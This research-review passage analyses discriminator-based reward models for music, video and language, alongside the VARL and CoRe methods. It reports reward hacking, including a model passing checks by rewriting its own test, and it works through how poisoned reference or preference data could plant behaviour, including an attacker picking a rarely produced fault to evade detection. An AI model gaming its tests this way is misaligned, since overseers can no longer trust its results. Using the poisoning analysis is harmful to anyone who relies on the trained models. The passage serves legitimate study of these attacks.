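The discriminator recovered about two thirds of the missing diversity without reducing harmony. Twelve experienced musicians also rated the new model significantly higher for speed of adaptation and the player's sense of control than an earlier model trained without a discriminator.

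But the discriminator did not prevent every kind of exploitation. The reward also included penalties for invalid output, silence, early endings and repetition. When Wu and colleagues removed all four, the model exploited the remaining rewards with sequences that were not valid chords, even though the discriminator was still part of the reward. This may be because the discriminator's term, $-\log(1-D)$, never falls below zero, so it can add to the total reward but not subtract from it. Invalid sequences can therefore still raise the total if they gain more from the frozen rewards than they lose from the discriminator's term.

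### Static videos

Video models provide the clearest evidence that updating the reward model is not enough. *CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that score a video while the generator is still removing noise from it, which avoids having to produce the finished frames. It first optimised Wan2.1, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, against a frozen reward model. Over 1,000 steps, the average reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74, while the share of test videos with clear motion fell from 68% to 28%. Halfway through, the reward model scored generated videos at 0.75 and real ones at 0.55.

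Su and colleagues then retrained the reward model on the generator's current output. The share of moving videos rose to 90% but had fallen to 19% by step 750. With a higher learning rate, the same collapse occurred by step 450. In these runs, the generator had to reach a fixed target score of 0.9. The reward model only weakly separated real videos from generated ones, scoring both at about 0.55, so the generator never reached the target and every step pushed it further.

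The CoRe method makes two changes. First, training stops pushing up a generated video's score once it matches the score of a real video for the same prompt. Second, an additional loss, called an anchor, pulls the internal features of the generated video towards those of the real one. The next table compares versions that started from the same partly trained model.

| Version | Videos with clear motion | Image quality |
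|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 67.9 |
| Updated reward, fixed target | 57% | 64.1 |
| Updated reward, target from real videos | 69% | 65.9 |
| The same with the anchor (two settings) | 82–85% | 61.2–61.5 |

CoRe therefore avoided the drift towards static videos but lost image quality. Its main results look better, with 87% moving videos and an average of 84.0 over six measures, compared with 81.4 for the original model. Those figures match neither of the anchored runs in the paper's list of all runs, whose averages work out at 81.0 and 81.4. The appendix also describes only 100 generator steps with the complete method. The version with a fixed target also looked healthy after 100 steps, so CoRe's stability over longer training is unproven.

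### Passing a test before the discriminator's score counts

Where software can check an answer, the discriminator does not need to judge whether it is correct. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combined the two signals in a method called VARL. A verifier, such as a set of tests for a computer program, passes or fails each answer, and the reward is

$$R(x,y)=\begin{cases}D(\phi(y),x)&\text{if the verifier passes }y\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

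$D$ is the estimated probability that the answer comes from the reference demonstrations, which are usually human work. The function $\phi$ selects the discriminator's input, which for stories is a summary of features such as plot, style and tone. When the discriminator received the full text instead, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories swung up and down during training.

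In a test on repairing faulty programs, VARL raised the share of correct repairs from 50% to 65% and kept the edits about as small as human ones. Training with the verifier alone reached similar accuracy, but the model rewrote whole programs. For stories, an AI judge replaced the verifier. Training on the judge's verdicts alone made more than half of the stories ominous in tone, compared with 10% of human ones. VARL stayed closer to the human mix of tones and raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%.

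The experiment most relevant to poisoning used a verifier that the model could cheat. The model had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target and return two files, its solution and the test that checks it, so it could pass by rewriting the test. The demonstrations came from another model, o4-mini, and 10% of them cheated this way.

Training on the demonstrations and then on the verifier's reward led to cheating in more than 96% of answers, even with a penalty for moving away from the demonstration-trained model. With VARL, cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to about 1%, while the share of problems the model really solved rose from 20% to 60%. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to associate it with the model and stopped rewarding it.

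The ideal formula predicts more cheating than this. Suppose honest attempts succeed 60% of the time, cheating always passes, and the discriminator can see only whether an answer cheats. If a share $c$ of the model's passing answers cheat, the expected rewards for cheating and for an honest attempt are equal when

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+c}=0.6\times\frac{0.9}{1.9-c}$$

which gives $c\approx0.21$. Below that share, cheating would pay better than honest work.

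The difference may arise because the discriminator also trains on old model outputs. Half of its examples of model output are sampled at random from all earlier passing answers, which would include the cheating from around step 30. The discriminator could therefore keep scoring cheating low after the model had mostly stopped. By then, the model would rarely produce a cheating answer that GRPO could reinforce. If this is right, contaminated references do less harm when the model starts by overproducing the same fault. An attacker could avoid this by planting a fault the model rarely produces by itself.

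The gate limits what an attacker can plant, because an answer that fails the verifier gets no reward, however common it is among the references. But a program can pass every test and still contain a security vulnerability, and a story has no correct answer to check. In the number task, cheating answers passed the gate, so only the discriminator could suppress them.

### Why updates do not remove poisoned references

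Each update gives the discriminator new examples of the generator's output. Their labels are reliable because the examples come directly from the generator. If the generator learns a trick that the references do not contain, the trick appears only in the generated examples, and the next update lowers its score.

A planted answer also appears among the references, so comparing outputs with references cannot distinguish it from a genuine answer. An update will lower its score only if the generator produces it more often than it appears in the references. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn that a model and its evaluator can adapt to each other until they share the same blind spots. Even a perfect discriminator would have such a blind spot if its references were poisoned.

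The measures that stabilised the video model could make this worse. CoRe pulls each generated video towards the real reference video for the same prompt, and Su and colleagues report that the generator copies the reference's camera and object motion. An altered reference video would therefore affect the generator through this pull as well as through the reward.

None of the GAD, CoRe, VARL or music experiments included an attacker who altered the reference data. The cheating demonstrations in the number task come closest, but they were not designed to survive training.

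### Poisoned preferences

Most reward models for language models learn from preferences instead of a reference set. In the standard method that Wang and colleagues describe, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model $r$ learns to predict their choices with the same Bradley–Terry formula. The developers then freeze it and train the language model to maximise the average reward minus $\beta$ times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model $\pi_0$. The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

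$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose that people compare 100,000 pairs of answers, and that a certain answer appears in 200 of them and wins half. If an attacker replaces 1,000 of the comparisons (1%) with ones that this answer wins, the answer will have about 1,100 wins and 100 losses, so its reward will be about $\log 11\approx2.4$ higher than that of a typical answer. Poisoning 1% of the teacher's answers in GAD had the same initial effect.

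The outcomes differ because the reward model stays frozen. A language model that gave the answer 0.1% of the time before training ends up giving it 1.1% of the time with $\beta=1$, 11% with $\beta=0.5$ and practically every time with $\beta=0.1$. In GAD, the discriminator's updates would hold a perfect student at 1.1%. The updates stop the student from amplifying the poison beyond its share of the data, but they do not remove it.

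The two attacks also require different access. An attacker poisoning GAD must add text to the set of teacher answers, while one poisoning preference data may only need to change which of two existing answers is marked as better. CoRe is vulnerable to both methods because it trains on pairs of real videos labeled by which one is better. Swapping those labels would make the worse video both the reward model's example of quality and the generator's target.
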